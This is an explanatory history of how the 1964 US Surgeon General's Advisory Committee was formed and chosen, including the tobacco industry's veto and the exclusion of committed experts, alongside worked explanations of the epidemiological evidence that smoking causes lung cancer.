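# How the 1964 Surgeon General's Advisory Committee judged that smoking causes lung cancer

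## Why did the US government appoint a committee when earlier panels had already blamed smoking?

The Surgeon General's Advisory Committee on Smoking and Health was a panel of ten scientists who reviewed the research on tobacco and disease for the US government between November 1962 and January 1964. The Surgeon General is the country's chief public health officer and at that time ran the Public Health Service, the federal health agency. Luther Terry, the physician who held the office, released the committee's report, *Smoking and Health*, on 11 January 1964. Its most famous conclusion was that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer in men. Several panels in the United States and Britain had already reached this conclusion in the previous seven years, as had Terry's predecessor.

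Lung cancer was rare at the start of the twentieth century. *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (Burney, 1959), by Leroy Burney, Terry's predecessor as Surgeon General, reported that the age-adjusted death rate from the disease among white American men rose from 3.8 per 100,000 in 1930 to 31.0 in 1956. Cigarette smoking spread over the same decades. The average American adult smoked 54 cigarettes in 1900 and 4,345 in 1963, according to *Clearing the Air* (LeMaistre, Shopland and Farber, 2024), a history of the committee by two of its members and three of its staff. The parallel rise was weak evidence that smoking caused the disease, because cars, tarred roads and factories also multiplied in those years. *The 2014 Surgeon General's Report* (Alberg, Shopland and Cummings, 2014) recounts that Richard Doll, the British epidemiologist whose studies became central to the case against cigarettes, at first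 suspected road tar.

### How researchers compared smokers with non-smokers

Nobody could order people at random to smoke for thirty years, so researchers had to compare people who had made the choice for themselves. One way is the retrospective study, now called a case-control study. The researcher finds patients with lung cancer, finds comparable people without it, and asks both groups about their past smoking. Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, cited a small American example by Schrek and co-workers: 14.6% of 82 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, against 23.9% of 522 men with cancers elsewhere in the body. In head counts that comes to:

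| | Lung cancer | Other cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 70 | 397 |
| Non-smokers | 12 | 125 |

The researchers chose how many patients of each kind to include, so these counts can be used to calculate an odds ratio but not the death rate of smokers. The lung cancer patients included 70 smokers and 12 non-smokers, odds of 5.8 to 1. The comparison patients included 397 smokers and 125 non-smokers, odds of 3.2 to 1. Dividing 5.8 by 3.2 gives an odds ratio of 1.8.

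For a rare disease, the odds ratio is very close to the ratio of the risks. If 2 in 1,000 smokers and 1 in 1,000 non-smokers get the disease, the ratio of risks is 2 and the odds ratio is 2.002. If half of smokers and a quarter of non-smokers get it, the ratio of risks is still 2 but the odds ratio is 3. Lung cancer is rare enough for the approximation to hold.

Schrek's 1.8 is fairly low, possibly because his comparison patients had other cancers, and smoking causes some of those. The statistician Jerome Cornfield combined 14 retrospective studies in 1956 and got 7.5. Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta pooled the retrospective lung cancer studies that the committee had cited and got 5.4 (*Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, 2006).

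Critics distrusted the retrospective method because a sick man may remember his smoking differently from a healthy one, and hospital patients may not resemble the population they came from. Researchers therefore turned to prospective studies, now called cohort studies, which record people's smoking first and then track who dies and from what cause. These studies are slow and expensive, but they measure death rates directly.

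E. Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn followed 187,783 white men aged 50 to 69 for the American Cancer Society. After 44 months, lung cancer had killed 15 of the 32,392 men who had never smoked and 249 of the 63,332 who had smoked only cigarettes. Adjusted for age, the rates were 12.8 and 127.2 deaths per 100,000 man-years (a man-year is one man followed for one year). The cigarette smokers' rate was therefore 9.9 times that of the men who had never smoked, a figure called the mortality ratio. Burney cited these figures alongside those of Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, who were following British doctors. In their study, the lung cancer death rate per 100,000 rose from 7 among non-smokers to 47, 86 and 166 in groups that smoked progressively more.

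A ratio of ten still does not prove that smoking causes the deaths. Smokers might differ from non-smokers in some other way that affects their death rate, a problem epidemiologists call confounding. Suppose smoking is harmless but city air raises the death rate from 10 per 100,000 in the country to 100 per 100,000 in cities, whether or not people smoke. If 80% of smokers but only 20% of non-smokers live in cities, the smokers' death rate is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10 = 82 per 100,000, and the non-smokers' is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 28. Smokers die at nearly three times the rate even though smoking is harmless. The difference disappears if we compare city smokers only with city non-smokers. In the real data the difference remained. Burney noted that non-smokers had less lung cancer in every controlled study, in both town and country.

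This arithmetic is also why researchers cared so much about the size of the ratio. In the example, city air multiplies the risk by ten and smokers are four times as likely to breathe it, but the false ratio is only 2.9. To account for a true tenfold difference, a third factor would have to raise the risk at least tenfold by itself and be at least ten times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

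### The verdicts before 1962

In June 1956 the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and two federal research institutes set up a Study Group on Smoking and Health. Its members held six two-day conferences and reviewed 16 studies from five countries. In 1957 they declared it "beyond reasonable doubt" that cigarette smoking was a causative factor in the rapid increase of epidermoid carcinoma, the type of lung cancer most closely tied to smoking. That year Britain's Medical Research Council, the government's research funding body, also concluded that the link between smoking and lung cancer was one of cause and effect.

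Burney followed on 12 July 1957 with the Public Health Service's first official statement, that "excessive smoking is one of the causative factors in lung cancer". In November 1959 he went further in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, calling smoking "the principal etiological factor" (the main cause) in the increase of the disease.

He relied on *Smoking and lung cancer*, a review that Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues had published in January of that year. They went through the published objections, including those of the statisticians R. A. Fisher, who suspected that heredity explained the link, and Joseph Berkson, who suspected biased samples. They argued that the excess risk among cigarette smokers was too large to be explained by something else. They also complained about the standard of proof, writing that if the same findings had concerned a new product with no large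 industry and no addicted customers behind it, people would generally regard the evidence as "beyond dispute".

Early in 1962, the Royal College of Physicians of London named cigarette smoking as a cause of lung cancer and bronchitis and sent the British government seven recommendations. Its committee had been at work since April 1959.

Several panels had already answered the scientific question, but their conclusions had little effect. A 1962 Gallup poll found that 38% of Americans believed smoking caused lung cancer, and more than half of American men smoked. The tobacco companies had a lot to do with this. *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014), a history and review from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, traces their strategy to a December 1953 meeting where executives agreed to fund their own research body and cast doubt on the evidence. When prospective studies appeared,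 the companies dismissed them as mere statistics. The American Medical Association, the main body of US doctors, also challenged Burney's 1959 statement.

The Public Health Service had done little about its own verdict on smoking. Parascandola (2001), in *Cigarettes and the US Public Health Service in the 1950s*, found that the agency turned down proposals for warning labels and school programmes throughout the decade. Its scientists and administrators thought their job was to gather evidence and assess it now and then, and Parascandola concludes that they acted only under outside pressure.

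Another weakness was that the people judging the evidence had often produced it. The 1959 review had six authors, including Hammond, who had run the Cancer Society's prospective study, and Ernst Wynder, who had run one of the first large retrospective studies. Two others, Abraham Lilienfeld and Michael Shimkin, had already signed the Study Group's verdict. An opponent could dismiss them as judges in their own case without disputing their statistics or reasoning.

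### From a letter to a committee

Outside pressure began on 1 June 1961, when the heads of four health organisations wrote to President John F. Kennedy to ask for a presidential commission on tobacco. Two of the organisations, the American Cancer Society and the American Heart Association, had sponsored the Study Group. The other two were the National Tuberculosis Association and the American Public Health Association. They wanted the commission to examine what business, government and charities should do about smoking, and to look for the remedy that would "interfere least with the freedom of industry or the happiness of individuals". They took it as given that smoking was harmful and did not want another ruling on that question.

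Kennedy refused on 29 June. In a reply drafted by the Department of Health, Education and Welfare, he said he was trying to abolish independent commissions and did not want to add one. Parascandola and colleagues record a more substantial reason from the administration's health officials, who believed that experts still disagreed about how much lung cancer was due to smoking and how much of it the country could prevent.

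The Cancer Society kept pressing its request. Its president, Harold Diehl, wrote to the department in September and got no answer. In October the Society's board proposed to give the correspondence to the newspapers if a personal approach also failed. The department then passed the request to Terry, who met the four organisations on 4 January 1962.

On 1 February Terry proposed a national commission to Abraham Ribicoff, the secretary of the department, and advised him to clear it with the White House because of the "touchy areas" involved. When nothing happened, he tried again on 16 April with a longer paper that called for a fresh look at Burney's 1959 position and gave seven reasons. *Introduction, Summaries, and Conclusions*, the opening part of the 1964 report, lists them. Two concern the evidence, namely new studies and the Royal College's review. Another is that medical opinion had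 shifted. The other four concern what others were doing or demanding. For example, Italy had banned tobacco advertising, and the Federal Trade Commission, which regulated US advertising, wanted technical guidance on cigarette labels. This second paper also stalled in Ribicoff's office.

A question at a press conference prompted the government to act. On 23 May 1962, L. Edgar Prina of the Washington *Evening Star* asked President Kennedy whether he and his health advisers agreed that smoking was causally connected with cancer and heart disease, and what the government should do. Kennedy, who had already been asked about falling share prices that afternoon, replied that the matter was "sensitive enough and the stock market is in sufficient difficulty" without an answer based on incomplete information (Kennedy, 1962, *The President's News Conference*). He promised a fuller reply the following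 week.

The White House now asked for the information it had been ignoring. It received a restatement of Terry's April proposal and approved it. On 7 June Terry announced that he would appoint an expert committee. At a press conference that afternoon, Kennedy said he supported the decision, that it answered the question he had been asked two weeks earlier, and that the work would continue into 1963.

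Historians disagree about what led to the committee. The National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health* credits the Royal College's report. Alberg and colleagues write that Prina asked about that report, but in the transcript he mentions only "a series of independent scientific investigations". LeMaistre and colleagues think that without Prina the study would not have started in 1962, if at all. Their claim about the date is plausible, but the substance of the plan was already in writing five weeks before he asked his question. In the same book, Kennedy uses the June press conference to promise the committee freedom from political interference, but the transcript contains only his general statement of support.

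Terry's announcement gave the committee a wide brief, which was to study and evaluate the evidence and "make whatever recommendations may be appropriate". Seven weeks later, on 24 July, he met the health organisations, several federal agencies, the American Medical Association and the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm. These groups would also help to draw up the list of candidates for the committee. At the meeting, they and Terry narrowed the brief by agreeing to split the work in two.

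Phase I was to be an "objective assessment of the nature and magnitude of the health hazard". A scientific committee would review all the available data, do no new research and deliver a technical report to the Surgeon General. Phase II would deal with what to do about the hazard, which was outside the committee's responsibility. The participants put off every decision about how to run Phase II until they had the Phase I report. They explained that recommending action needed different skills from assessing a hazard, and that many possible actions fell to other agencies. Terry hoped to finish Phase I in about six months, but it took thirteen.

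### A delaying tactic, or a verdict that opponents could not dismiss?

Parascandola and colleagues report that public health activists saw the committee as another way of stalling, and the activists had reason to. The four organisations had asked what to do about a known danger. A year later the government gave them an inquiry into whether the danger was real, and the July meeting then removed the inquiry's power to make recommendations. Tobacco had $8 billion in yearly sales, and the federal government relied partly on tobacco taxes. Kennedy's first public comment on the subject was about the stock market. The government took no notable step against smoking in the 31 months between the organisations' letter and the 1964 report.

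The other reading is that the government wanted a verdict from people whom nobody could accuse of having already made up their minds, because another from the usual people would have changed nothing. Parascandola and colleagues attribute this aim to Terry, and American Heritage's *Hazardous to Your Health* says health officials wanted "a kind of supreme court of medicine". Terry's methods fit this reading. He brought the tobacco industry into the consultations from the start and barred candidates who had taken a public position on smoking, neither of which he needed to do merely to delay.

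Terry gave a plainer explanation in his foreword to the Public Health Service's *Smoking and Health*. He wrote that much new data had accumulated since 1959, when the agency had looked mainly at lung cancer. That is true, and the committee's remit included heart disease and other illnesses. But it is a weak reason for reopening the lung cancer question, because the new data agreed with the old.

The charge of delay applies much more to the White House than to Terry. Kennedy's staff turned down the commission in 1961, and Terry's two papers then went unanswered until a reporter made it awkward to stay silent. Terry pressed for the inquiry twice when he could have dropped it without harm to himself. The fullest account of his motives may be biased, because it comes from men who worked for the committee and dedicated their book to him. But in his April paper, written before anyone knew the outcome,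 he was already asking for a new look at the agency's position.

Even on the kinder reading, the design had drawbacks. A verdict that opponents could not dismiss took 19 months from the day Terry announced the committee, and it came with no plan for acting on it because the July meeting had left Phase II undefined.

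## How were the ten members chosen, and what did the tobacco industry's veto do?

The people who divided the inquiry into two phases on 24 July 1962 also agreed how to choose the scientists. According to LeMaistre and colleagues, eleven representatives of ten organisations met Terry that day. Three of the four health organisations that had written to Kennedy in 1961 sent one person each; the fourth, the American Public Health Association, does not appear among those present. The American College of Chest Physicians, the Federal Trade Commission, the Food and Drug Administration and the White House science office also sent one each, and the American Medical Association sent two.

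The tobacco industry had the other two places. George Allen, a former diplomat, was president of the Tobacco Institute. Clarence Cook Little, a biologist, was scientific director of the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, the companies' own research body. Little had long maintained that people who singled out smoking were oversimplifying. Newsweek (1963) reported that his organisation had awarded $6.25 million in grants, and that its offices were three floors below those of Hill and Knowlton, the public relations firm that advised both it and the Tobacco Institute. The 1964 report's list of participants includes the Tobacco Institute but not Little's organisation.

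The group settled on a committee of about a dozen, chaired by Terry or his deputy, James Hundley. They wanted people skilled at interpreting scientific data in particular fields. They ruled out anyone who had taken a strong public position on smoking, for or against, and anyone who would represent an organisation. Terry asked everyone to come back three days later with names.

### From 155 names to ten

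On 27 July the organisations pooled their suggestions into a master list of 155 physicians and scientists. Terry gave them until 3 August to strike out any name, for any reason or none. They struck out five, leaving 150.

From this point Peter Hamill, a 36-year-old epidemiologist who ran investigations for the Public Health Service's air pollution division, did most of the choosing. Terry made him the committee's medical coordinator and told him to approach candidates, judge them and, if he saw fit, promise them a seat on the spot. Hamill cut the list to 118 and then to 69, sorted the remaining candidates by discipline, and sent Terry ten names. Terry accepted all ten and sent them to the White House for Kennedy's approval. In a letter dated 14 September, he invited Charles LeMaistre, a Dallas lung specialist, and offered him $50 a day plus travel. Terry announced the full membership on 28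 October.

That account matches the 1964 report, in which the committee wrote that Terry had selected the ten from the final list, but LeMaistre and colleagues describe a messier process. At least four of the men Hamill wanted turned him down: William Gardner, Henry Kaplan, Mortimer Spiegelman and Walsh McDermott. Spiegelman suggested the Harvard statistician William Cochran in his place, and McDermott pressed for LeMaistre. Only seven of the ten members came from the original list. Hamill needed fresh approval for the other three, Cochran, Stanhope Bayne-Jones and John Hickam, and all the organisations that had drawn up the list gave it.

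Several of those who accepted had first refused. They were busy, they had sat on committees before, and colleagues asked them why they wanted to get mixed up in such a mess. Hamill visited candidates at their universities and told them that Terry had promised almost unconditional support. Jacob Furth, a cancer biologist at Columbia, agreed only after making Hamill confirm that the work was important, was different from anything Furth had done before, and needed him.

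### What Hamill was looking for

LeMaistre and colleagues reproduce Hamill's written account of his criteria. He put lack of bias first, and his standard was stricter than the July meeting's. Members had to have announced no conclusion and also still be open on the subject "professionally and personally". He wrote that each of them must have the endorsement of all the interested groups, inside and outside the Public Health Service. The industry was one of those groups, so he was looking for people it would accept, which is a stronger condition than choosing from whatever names were left after the vetoes.

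Competence came next, and he distinguished it from prestige. He also wanted people who could think across categories and weigh tobacco against air pollution, exposure at work, infection and inherited constitution. He thought intelligence might matter more than any other personal quality. Kenneth Endicott, the head of the National Cancer Institute, had told him that one candidate was so clever he would make an important contribution even if he were a shoemaker.

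In the rest of the note, Hamill considered how the ten would behave as a group. He looked for skill in argument, audacity, and a willingness to do the work, and he wanted "working thinkers not armchair philosophers". He deliberately mixed temperaments, listing "several great dissenters" and some fiery men alongside the calm and kind ones. He also wanted a man from each major section of the country, and at least one whom the industry's research body had been the first to recommend, adding in brackets that he had chosen two.

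Hamill does not identify the two in the note. He evidently wrote it before the line-up was final, because he lists Spiegelman, who declined, as one of his choices. One or even both of the industry's men may therefore have dropped out before the committee met. But Hamill plainly intended to do more than tolerate industry nominees, since he reserved a place for one.

### The ten members

The last column of this table comes from Time's *Smoking*, an article that appeared in the week after the 1964 report.

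| Member | Post | Field | Tobacco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanhope Bayne-Jones | Retired; former dean of medicine, Yale | Bacteriology, public health | None |
| Walter Burdette | Head of surgery, Utah | Surgery, genetics | None |
| William Cochran | Professor of statistics, Harvard | Statistics | Cigarettes |
| Emmanuel Farber | Chairman of pathology, Pittsburgh | Pathology | None |
| Louis Fieser | Professor of organic chemistry, Harvard | Chemistry of cancer-causing hydrocarbons | Cigarettes |
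| Jacob Furth | Professor of pathology, Columbia | Cancer biology | None |
| John Hickam | Chairman of internal medicine, Indiana | Heart and lung disease | None |
| Charles LeMaistre | Professor of medicine, Texas Southwestern | Lung disease, preventive medicine | Pipe |
| Leonard Schuman | Professor of epidemiology, Minnesota | Epidemiology | Cigarettes |
| Maurice Seevers | Chairman of pharmacology, Michigan | Habit-forming drugs, anaesthesia | Cigars |

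Eight of the ten were medical doctors; Cochran and Fieser were not. As Parascandola and colleagues point out, the committee had only one epidemiologist, Schuman, and one statistician, Cochran, although the case against cigarettes rested mainly on comparisons of large groups of smokers and non-smokers. The other eight knew about tumours, tissues, chemicals, drugs and patients. This equipped them well to judge whether tobacco smoke could plausibly cause lung cancer, but much less well to judge whether a retrospective study had chosen its comparison patients badly, so the committee relied heavily on Schuman and Cochran for questions of that kind.

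The choice makes more sense given Hamill's aims for the committee. The companies had dismissed the prospective studies as mere statistics, and could have dismissed a panel of statisticians the same way. The question also involved chemistry, animal experiments, and diseases of the heart and airways, and a dozen seats were few for that many fields. Terry left two of them empty in case the committee later needed someone else.

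Hamill tried to balance the committee by region, but no member held a post in any of the six tobacco states that Newsweek listed (Virginia, North Carolina, South Carolina, Kentucky, Tennessee and Georgia). The committee also had no women. Donald Shopland, who joined its staff straight from school and later co-wrote the history with LeMaistre, told the Cancer History Project that Hamill had approached 12 or 15 people, all of them men.

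Time counted five of the ten members as tobacco users. There may have been a sixth, because a Newsweek reporter who described a meeting in November 1963 wrote that Furth was smoking a cigar. Eugene Guthrie, the physician who replaced Hamill as staff director when Hamill fell ill in 1963, told an interviewer for the LBJ Presidential Library (1990) that three members practically chain-smoked cigarettes, which matches the three cigarette smokers on Time's list. Some critics thought the Public Health Service should have barred smokers, but the committee's tobacco use was fairly typical of American men. Terry smoked cigarettes when the study began and switched to a pipe halfway through.

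Shopland thinks the members' own smoking mattered at first, because smokers at the time "didn't want to believe this stuff" and the members were no different. If he is right, their bias favoured cigarettes. This makes the verdict more credible, since three of the men who signed it were heavy smokers and were unlikely to have been motivated by a dislike of smoking.

Members' links to the industry are harder to establish than their smoking habits. When Guthrie's interviewer asked whether some members were more allied with the tobacco industry and some more with the Cancer Society, he said yes and added that the screening had produced "a strange group of bedfellows", but he gave no names and did not explain what he meant by allied. Newsweek counted some 141 researchers who had received money from Little's organisation, so a scientist it recommended in 1962 could well have been a grantee, though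 he could equally have been someone it respected but had no connection with. Hamill and Guthrie show that the committee included or nearly included people with whom the industry felt comfortable, but not that any member was in its pay.

### Did the industry strike anyone off?

Shopland told the Cancer History Project that every organisation involved had "complete veto power" over the list, and that the industry in effect approved all ten members by not vetoing them. There is only poor evidence that the companies shaped the panel by removing the people they feared.

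The right of veto certainly existed. The committee recorded in its 1964 report that any organisation could veto any name without giving reasons. Guthrie also remembered that each side could "blackball" whomever it wished, but he did not say that either side had done so. His account is weaker evidence than the committee's, because he arrived long after the selection and misremembered the committee as having twelve or fourteen members.

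Hamill is the main witness on whether the industry used its veto. LeMaistre and colleagues report his statement that the tobacco representatives did not ask for any name to be removed. He was at the July meetings and handled the list afterwards, so he was in a position to know. But he was answering a question from his co-authors roughly forty years later, and he had an interest in the reputation of a committee he had put together himself. His answer is more believable because it is favourable to the industry. He and his co-authors accuse the tobacco companies of a great deal elsewhere in their book, so a story about the companies purging the list would have suited them well.

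It is unclear why the five missing names were dropped. LeMaistre and colleagues write that the five failed to meet the criteria, but also that everyone on the master list had already met them. In his interview Shopland said only that "somebody else", not the industry, had eliminated them. Both accounts could be true if one of the other organisations noticed, say, that a nominee had once made a speech about smoking and asked Terry to drop him. This is a guess, since neither account names the five or the person who objected.

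Even if Hamill was wrong and the industry struck all five, this would have only slightly changed the average makeup of a committee drawn at random. For example, if 90 of the 155 candidates privately leaned towards blaming cigarettes, ten people drawn from the full list would include 5.8 of them on average (10 × 90/155). If the industry had identified and struck five of those 90, the average would have fallen to 5.7 (10 × 85/150). To lower it to four, the industry would have had to strike 47 of them.

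Hamill did not draw names at random, so a strike against someone he was certain to pick would have had more effect. But the industry had little chance to target such people. Strikes were due by 3 August, three weeks before Terry announced Hamill's appointment, and nobody outside the Public Health Service could have known then which few of the 155 names would matter.

The industry had a much better opportunity to use its veto later, when the organisations had to approve Cochran, Bayne-Jones and Hickam. Each man was by then proposed for a specific seat, so a single objection would have kept him off the committee. The industry accepted all three, including Cochran, who was the committee's only statistician and the person best placed to test the companies' favourite argument.

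Hamill's discretion affected the membership far more than the strikes did. The strikes removed 3% of the list, and he then passed over more than nine in ten of the remaining names, using criteria he had largely written himself. If the industry influenced who served, it more likely did so through his decision to find a place for someone it had recommended.

### What a veto can do when nobody uses it

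A veto can affect who is nominated even if nobody uses it, because an organisation that wants its candidates to survive will not nominate someone the other side is sure to strike. The Cancer Society could have avoided proposing a combative surgeon for this reason, and Little could have held back a scientist well known for defending cigarettes. The count of strikes would not reveal such restraint. Nobody has produced direct evidence that it happened in July 1962, but Hamill's note shows the same reasoning at a later stage, since he would consider only men whom every group endorsed.

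The rule against public positions also kept out the scientists the tobacco companies had most reason to fear, those who had run the big studies, such as Hammond and Wynder. Once the industry had agreed to that rule, it had few people left to veto. So even if the industry removed nobody, as Hamill testified, it may already have got much of what it wanted before the list existed.

Health charities had the same veto, though, and could strike candidates who seemed too friendly to tobacco just as easily as Little and Allen could strike those who seemed hostile. When both sides have a veto, they tend to remove people with strong views on either side, and here that left eminent people with no record on smoking. This did not mean they would reach a moderate conclusion, because the industry had no further say once Terry had appointed the ten.

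The veto's clearest effect came after the committee had finished. The tobacco industry had been able to remove any member and had let all ten stand, so it could not easily complain that the panel was stacked. *Life* magazine acknowledged on 24 January 1964 that the charges against cigarettes were old, but said that they now carried greater authority because they came from distinguished medical men "whose appointments were approved by the tobacco industry", as quoted in the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*. The government gave the members a prominent place when Terry presented the report on national television. All ten sat directly behind him, as Brandt describes in *The Cigarette, Risk, and American Culture*.

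The industry's behaviour fits this account. Two months before the report came out, Little told Newsweek that his organisation had been scrupulously careful to say nothing that might look like an attempt to influence the committee. Someone close to the Tobacco Institute said the industry could tell science to drop dead, abandon ship, or "challenge the report and weaken its impact", and hinted that the last was the logical choice. The Institute was already collecting data for a rebuttal. Yet when the report came out, the Institute's public response was confined to the evidence. *The New York Times* reported the next day that the Institute called the report "not final chapter" and said scientists should do more research. LeMaistre and colleagues add that the companies later praised Terry for the fairness of the study's design, which would have made it awkward to call the committee biased.

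The selection rules that gave Terry this protection also made people suspect that the committee would favor the industry. David Rutstein of Harvard Medical School protested to the White House about the rules before any members had been chosen. Members of the public wrote to Terry. A couple from Hopkins, Minnesota, asked how a committee could be unbiased when it was "selected in part from names submitted by the tobacco industry". Mae Shelton of Louisville, Kentucky, wondered how much the industry was paying the members and predicted that the review would be "just a SHAM to fool the people".

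These correspondents turned out to be wrong about the committee, but their objection was reasonable in the autumn of 1962, and it points to a weakness in the design. The industry's part in the selection could lend authority only to a verdict against the industry. If the same ten men had found the evidence against cigarettes inconclusive, critics would have pointed first to the veto and the seat for an industry nominee, and the public would have had no good way to tell whether the finding was honest or the result of industry influence.

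## Was it right to exclude scientists who had taken a public position?

Critics disliked the industry's part in choosing the committee, and they also objected to the rule, agreed at the July 1962 meeting, against members who had taken a strong public position on smoking. Accounts differ on how strict this rule was. In the 1964 Public Health Service report, the committee left out the word "strong" and wrote that the screeners took particular care to remove anyone with a public position on the questions at issue. Shopland remembers a broader rule, and told the Cancer History Project that the organisations did not want "anybody who really knew anything about the issue".

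The rule allowed a scientist who had studied smoking for years to serve if he had kept his opinion to himself. Hardly anyone met that condition, because researchers state their conclusions when they publish. The rule excluded Cornfield, Haenszel, Hammond, Lilienfeld, Shimkin and Wynder, who wrote the 1959 review that Burney relied on. It also excluded Daniel Horn, Hammond's partner in the Cancer Society study, and Harold Dorn of the National Cancer Institute, who had followed 248,000 US veterans and found that smokers died of lung cancer at ten times the rate of non-smokers.

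The rule also excluded Joseph Berkson and the tobacco industry's own Clarence Cook Little, who both doubted that smoking had been shown to cause lung cancer. But the people who had run the large prospective studies had all taken positions against cigarettes, so the rule excluded more of that side's experts.

Terry, as chairman, kept quiet too. Newsweek reported in November 1963 that he would not even discuss his own switch to a pipe, for fear of seeming to "pre-judge my committee".

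### The Kraybill affair

On 24 August 1962 Terry named Herman Kraybill executive director of the study. Kraybill was a scientist at the National Cancer Institute who had worked mainly on nutrition, and LeMaistre and colleagues write that he was also meant to be the committee's eleventh member. Within two weeks he told a reporter back home that current information "definitely suggests tobacco is a health hazard". He also offered a scale of damage to the heart and lungs, with non-smokers at 1, pipe and cigar smokers at 2, and cigarette smokers at 6 or 7.

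Hill and Knowlton, the industry's public relations firm, quoted the interview in a confidential memorandum to the Tobacco Institute's members on 6 September. Kraybill had to step down before the committee first met in November. The memorandum shows that the industry noticed his remarks at once, but not that it asked for his removal. It may not have needed to ask, because Kraybill was in charge of the staff and his remarks conflicted with Terry's promise of an inquiry by people with no declared view.

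Kraybill's statement was milder than his employer's official position. In 1959 Burney had called smoking the main cause of the rise in lung cancer, and the committee noted in 1964 that the Public Health Service had never changed that position. In February 1962 Kenneth Endicott, who ran the National Cancer Institute, had told Congress that the evidence was strong enough to justify an intensive educational campaign. Endicott kept his job, and Hamill later took his advice about candidates for the committee.

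Nobody replaced Kraybill, although Hamill repeatedly asked for a replacement. Hamill did the executive director's work on top of his own for nine months. By August 1963 he was exhausted and had three ruptured discs in his neck, and his doctor made him take leave. Eugene Guthrie took over without a handover, just as the staff were trying to put the report together. He depended on Mildred Bull, originally hired as Hamill's secretary, because she was the person who knew what was going on.

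The empty post added to the trouble caused by the Public Health Service, which staffed the study thinly and relied on people borrowed from other agencies. There was a case for removing Kraybill, because the executive director would have overseen the background papers that the members were to work from. But leaving the job empty did not make the study any more impartial. It was also avoidable, since Terry found a new staff director quickly enough when Hamill fell ill.

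### Rutstein's objection

David Rutstein attacked the rule against public positions in a protest to the White House dated 20 August 1962. He wrote that "almost everyone who has been concerned with the problem has taken a stand". If so, the rule disqualified nearly everyone who had studied the question, and the organisations would choose among the rest on other grounds. Rutstein called this a popularity contest. He wanted the best scientists, whatever they had said before, and a report like the one from the Royal College of Physicians.

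Rutstein also feared an American version of Lysenkoism. The Soviet state had forced its biologists to accept the agronomist Trofim Lysenko's rejection of genetics. Rutstein thought that commercial interests might determine which facts the American public heard, as ideology had in the Soviet Union.

Two of the men Hamill chose, Cochran and Fieser, were eminent colleagues of Rutstein's at Harvard, but this answers only part of his complaint. The members were excellent scientists, but their unfamiliarity with this subject slowed them down. Shopland recalls that they spent their first two meetings working out what to do with some 7,000 studies.

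At the first of those meetings James Hundley, Terry's deputy, suggested that the committee accept a recent book by Larson, Haag and Silvette as a fair summary of everything published up to 1958. The members said they did not know the book and wanted to be sure it was unbiased. The tobacco industry had helped pay for it. Consultants then had to review it, and most judged its conclusions biased, so the committee used it only as a guide to the literature. Hammond or Wynder could probably have warned the members about the book at that first meeting.

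Rutstein's premise also raises the problem that favouring undecided scientists tilts a panel towards doubt. By 1962, most scientists who knew the evidence well had an opinion about it. Some of the undecided had been busy with other things, but others had looked at the evidence and found it weak, so the rule would tend to pick some people whom the studies had failed to convince. This tilt makes a finding against cigarettes more impressive, but it also makes the panel more likely to clear them wrongly.

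LeMaistre and colleagues argue that the members' ignorance helped because it made them wary of shortcuts. When Hundley proposed to start from 1958, Schuman objected that many current studies rested on earlier assumptions that the members were not ready to accept. Scientists who had accepted those assumptions years earlier might not have wanted to reopen them. The argument is plausible, but it comes from people who were on the committee or its staff and had reason to present its weakness as a strength. Shopland, who admires the result, concedes in the same book that nobody today would set up a panel on climate change this way.

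### Why an uncommitted panel might persuade more people

The best reply to Rutstein is that the government already had verdicts from experts who had taken a public position, and too few people had believed them. When Burney published his 1959 statement, John Talbott, the editor of the American Medical Association's journal, replied that "a number of authorities" had examined the same evidence and disagreed. He named none of them, but hundreds of newspapers carried the story. Hundley told the committee that the Public Health Service had not followed up with a national campaign because the health community was not convinced enough to support one. Talbott could have answered another verdict from Hammond and Wynder the same way, but that answer was harder to use against ten people who had not publicly taken either side. Time wrote in January 1964 that the source of the committee's conclusion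 was more significant than its wording.

An invented example shows how much a verdict's source can matter. Suppose a doctor thinks it equally likely that smoking does or does not cause lung cancer, and then hears a panel's verdict. A panel of known supporters of the causal view says "cause" with probability 0.95 when smoking is a cause and 0.60 when it is not. For an uncommitted panel, the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.10.

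Suppose the true answer is "cause" for 100 of 200 questions of this kind. The supporters say "cause" for 95 of those 100 and for 60 of the others, so when they say it they are right in 95 of 155 cases, or 61%. The uncommitted panel says it for 80 of the 100 and for 10 of the others, so when it says "cause" it is right in 80 of 90 cases, or 89%. The doctor's belief in "cause" should therefore rise from 50% to 61% if the supporters give that answer, or to 89% if the panel does.

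| | Known supporters | Uncommitted panel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief after the verdict "cause" | 61% | 89% |
| Belief after the verdict "not a cause" | 11% | 18% |
| True causes missed, out of 100 | 5 | 20 |

The uncommitted panel is more persuasive when it concludes that smoking causes lung cancer, but it misses a true cause four times as often. That is a serious drawback when tens of millions of people use the product every day. If the panels conclude that smoking is not a cause, the supporters are more persuasive because they have gone against their known leaning.

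The example assumes that the doctor knows these probabilities and learns only the verdict. A doctor who read the evidence would care less about who had signed the report. The example also assumes that both answers are equally likely at the start. If "cause" were the true answer to 90% of such questions, the supporters would make about 10 or 11 mistakes in every 100 and the uncommitted panel would make 19. Someone who thought the matter nearly settled therefore had good reason to prefer the supporters, while someone undecided had good reason to trust the uncommitted panel.

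The result depends mostly on the figure of 0.60, which means that the supporters would usually blame smoking even if it were harmless. That might be true of people who made up their minds before seeing any data, but it is unfair to researchers who blamed smoking because of what they found. If these researchers' false alarm rate were also 0.10, their verdict would raise the doctor's belief to 90%, and they would still miss only 5 true causes in 100, making them the better panel in every respect. But an outsider cannot easily tell which kind of supporter he is listening to.

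### How the excluded experts took part

The committee kept these scientists off the panel but used their knowledge. In the acknowledgements of the U.S. Public Health Service's 1964 *Report of the Advisory Committee to the Surgeon General*, the members thanked Hammond, Cornfield, Haenszel and Lilienfeld, four of the six scientists who wrote the 1959 review. They also thanked Doll, Horn and Dorn and, from the other side, Berkson, Little and the major cigarette companies. Wynder, Shimkin and Kraybill are not listed, but the committee apologised for any accidental omissions, so they may still have contributed.

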